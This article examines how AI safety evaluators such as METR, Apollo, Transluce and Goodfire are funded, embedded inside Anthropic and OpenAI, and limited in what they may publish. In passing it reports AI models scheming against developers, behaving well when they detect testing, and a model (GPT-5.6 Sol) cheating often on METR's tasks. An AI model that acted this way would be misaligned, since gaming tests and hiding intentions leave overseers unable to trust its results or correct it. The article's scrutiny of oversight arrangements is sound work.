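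METR, the nonprofit that helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, takes no payment for its assessments. It relies on donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office. In late 2025, METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in the following year. METR says it can't accept donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. This rules out much of the money that Anthropic's staff have pledged, at least while they work there. Some AI wealth can still reach METR indirectly, because it receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs.

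METR accepts free use of the companies' models, in an amount it describes as significant. It could probably replace this subsidy with donations, since the access it used in the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, or 8 percent of what it wanted for one line of work. But donations couldn't buy permission to use an unreleased model, because the company doesn't sell that permission.

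Apollo Research is closer to a business. It studies whether models "scheme", or secretly work against their developers. It began as a nonprofit and later spun off a for-profit company to grow, according to *Don't default to nonprofit* by Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a donation platform. Manifund lists Apollo among the organizations that sell safety services to AI labs or to companies that use AI. Apollo's website advertises a monitoring product called Watcher. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI, for instance to test whether a kind of training stops models from scheming. The share of Apollo's income that comes from AI companies is not established, though it would be the best single measure of how much Apollo has to lose by offending one.

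Secrecy about funding can do more damage than the funding itself. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, and Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in January 2025 that the contract had barred the group from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness.

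OpenAI could also see most of the FrontierMath problems and their solutions. It had agreed only verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI would not see. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. This is weak evidence of misconduct, since the public version was a different model, OpenAI had probably given the earlier one more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But Epoch would have found it much easier to defend the original score if it had disclosed the funding at the start. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, but a company could just as easily pay for a safety test and announce its own score.

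### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, though it stands to get more work if companies agree.

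In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access to the company and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can require certain redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

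Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same month. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that sells interpretability tools. The table compares the main terms.

| Assessor | Payment | Limits on publication | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None, but Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto conclusions | Not established |
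| METR at OpenAI | None | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Two assessments planned |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not established | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not established | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings | Not established |

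OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September, it had already published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix a problem before anyone reports it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Computer security researchers often give companies this time, because publishing a flaw early can help attackers. A delay is harder to justify when the finding concerns a weak safety process that no attacker could exploit. It is not established how long a delay OpenAI can request.

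In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

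The report still raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help, and some people called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An assessor can therefore publish a worrying conclusion under these terms. But readers have to take much of it on trust because they can't examine the evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

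OpenAI's agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

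Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow Apollo to disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumors, and the right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to answer. But an employee with a concern about a manager may not want it to go through a process that the company runs.

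Employees have good reason to be careful about talking to outside evaluators. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Nobody outside the company has established what they shared, but Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company may legitimately keep secret. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who explained that California law protects whistleblowers who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to a private group. An evaluator's access to staff therefore depends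 largely on what the company permits.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about that model.

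The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the committee. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the committee would otherwise depend heavily on the company's own staff to learn of a danger. The public still has to rely on the committee to act on the findings.

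It is unclear whether either company can end an agreement early. OpenAI has little need for that right with Apollo or Transluce, because their access expires after a few weeks or months. OpenAI plans a larger assessment with Transluce in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore publish its first report while hoping for deeper access from OpenAI, the company it has just assessed.

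### Selling safety as a service

Some safety researchers would rather sell a product than rely on donations. Manifund argues that a nonprofit may wait 3 to 12 months between rounds of fundraising, and that its donors have to guess whether its work will eventually help anyone. A company that sells a tool for monitoring AI agents can find out within days whether people want it. Its income can grow without the approval of the field's few grantmakers, whose number can't grow as fast as funding is expected to. It can also offer shares to engineers who might otherwise join an AI lab.

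A nonprofit can also get some of these benefits. Manifund, for example, covers most of its costs with a 5 percent fee on donations made through its platform. If donors and researchers stop finding the platform useful, that income stops. A research group that earned a third of its budget from fees like these could lose a large grant without closing.

However, customers then decide which questions get researched. Manifund accepts that a business gets paid only for benefits it can withhold from people who don't pay, and published research is free to everyone. Suppose a firm has ten researchers who could either build a monitor that catches AI agents deleting files or study whether a lab's training method teaches models to hide their intentions. Thousands of companies might buy the monitor, but the main potential buyer of the study is the lab itself, which may prefer not to know the result. The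 firm will probably build the monitor, even if the study would prevent more harm.

A safety firm's incentives depend on who its customers are. A bank that uses AI agents wants to know about their flaws before it loses money, so a firm that sells to banks has good reason to look for those flaws. A firm that sells to the lab that built the agents has less reason to publicize them. Selling to users also creates a bias, because a firm that sells protection against scheming models earns more when people fear them.

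Goodfire's role at OpenAI shows how a safety business can move away from public oversight. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this closely resembles contract work, though it may still make the models safer. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire's owners gave up a large sum to remain separate, but they also know how much a client whose models they assess might pay for the company.

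Manifund advises that anyone who wants to be a watchdog for AI labs "probably shouldn't take money from AI labs".

### Free of the money, dependent on access

METR follows that advice, but it still can't test closed models before release without the developer's involvement. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports that METR had published by October 2026 on particular models or groups of models. METR worked in partnership with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so METR needed nobody's permission. It has also tested closed models after their release without the developer's involvement.

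Access also affects what an evaluator can conclude. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated often. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of its figures reliable. It relied partly on test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

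METR was also reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model misbehaving inside the company and had told METR about it. That is reasonable, since a developer that catches small problems is more likely to catch large ones. But OpenAI chose which incidents to share, and METR had no way to search for others.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report before METR could publish it. METR informally understood that the review would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI had paid METR nothing, and METR's donors could not have given it the right to publish without OpenAI's approval.

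Personal ties between evaluators and AI companies could remain even if payments were banned. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared workspace that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the legal standard for company auditors. He also points out that a bank can't take away its supervisors' authority, while METR has only the authority Anthropic allows it.

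Gyges's flat no to his own question goes too far, because Anthropic can't easily throw METR out after a critical report without drawing more attention to the report, and METR's conclusions about AI speeding up research did reach the public. But this protection depends on how much Anthropic cares about its reputation at the time. It would be weakest if Anthropic thought a rival was about to overtake it, or if it had already decided to release a model that METR considered dangerous.
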